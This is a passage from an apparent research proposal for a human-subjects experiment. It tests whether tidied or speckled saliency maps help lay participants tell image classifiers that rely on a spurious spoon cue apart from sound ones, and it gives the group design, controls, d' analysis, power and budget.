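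Participants judge one network at a time, using eight photographs shown with the network's answers. The team chooses photographs for which a spoon network and a sound network gave the same answers, four right and four wrong, so participants can tell the two networks apart only from the maps. To avoid drawing attention to the spoon, the team then asks whether each of five features matters to the network: the object's shape, its handle, its colour, the table and the spoon.

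The team recruits 600 people who have never studied or worked in machine learning and divides them into six equal groups. Four groups see the same maps, each in a different combination of version (speckled or tidied) and format (heatmaps or equal-area masks). The fifth sees no maps. The sixth sees maps from a network picked at random, which look right but contain no information about the network being explained. Before seeing any maps, everyone uses a 5-by-5 grid to mark the regions they expect to matter. They rate the maps only at the end.

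Each person judges ten spoon networks and ten sound ones. An answer that the spoon matters counts as a hit for a spoon network and a false alarm for a sound one. In the two control groups, $d'$ should be close to zero. If it isn't, people are using something other than the maps to tell the networks apart, and the team has to fix that first.

The study mainly compares tidied maps with speckled ones, combining heatmaps and masks. That gives 2,000 answers for each kind of network and each kind of map, enough to detect a difference of about 0.17 in $d'$ if all answers were independent. Because people, networks and photographs all vary, the team treats them as samples. It also decides in advance that the smallest difference that matters is 0.3, or about five or six percentage points of accuracy. If tidied maps get higher ratings and the data rule out a gain of 0.3, people like them better without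 learning appreciably more from them.

Paying the participants 12 pounds an hour for 20 minutes each would cost 2,400 pounds. The team should then repeat the experiment with a cue that isn't a separate object, such as slightly warmer light in all the pictures of mugs, because a saliency map can mark a spoon but not the colour of the light.
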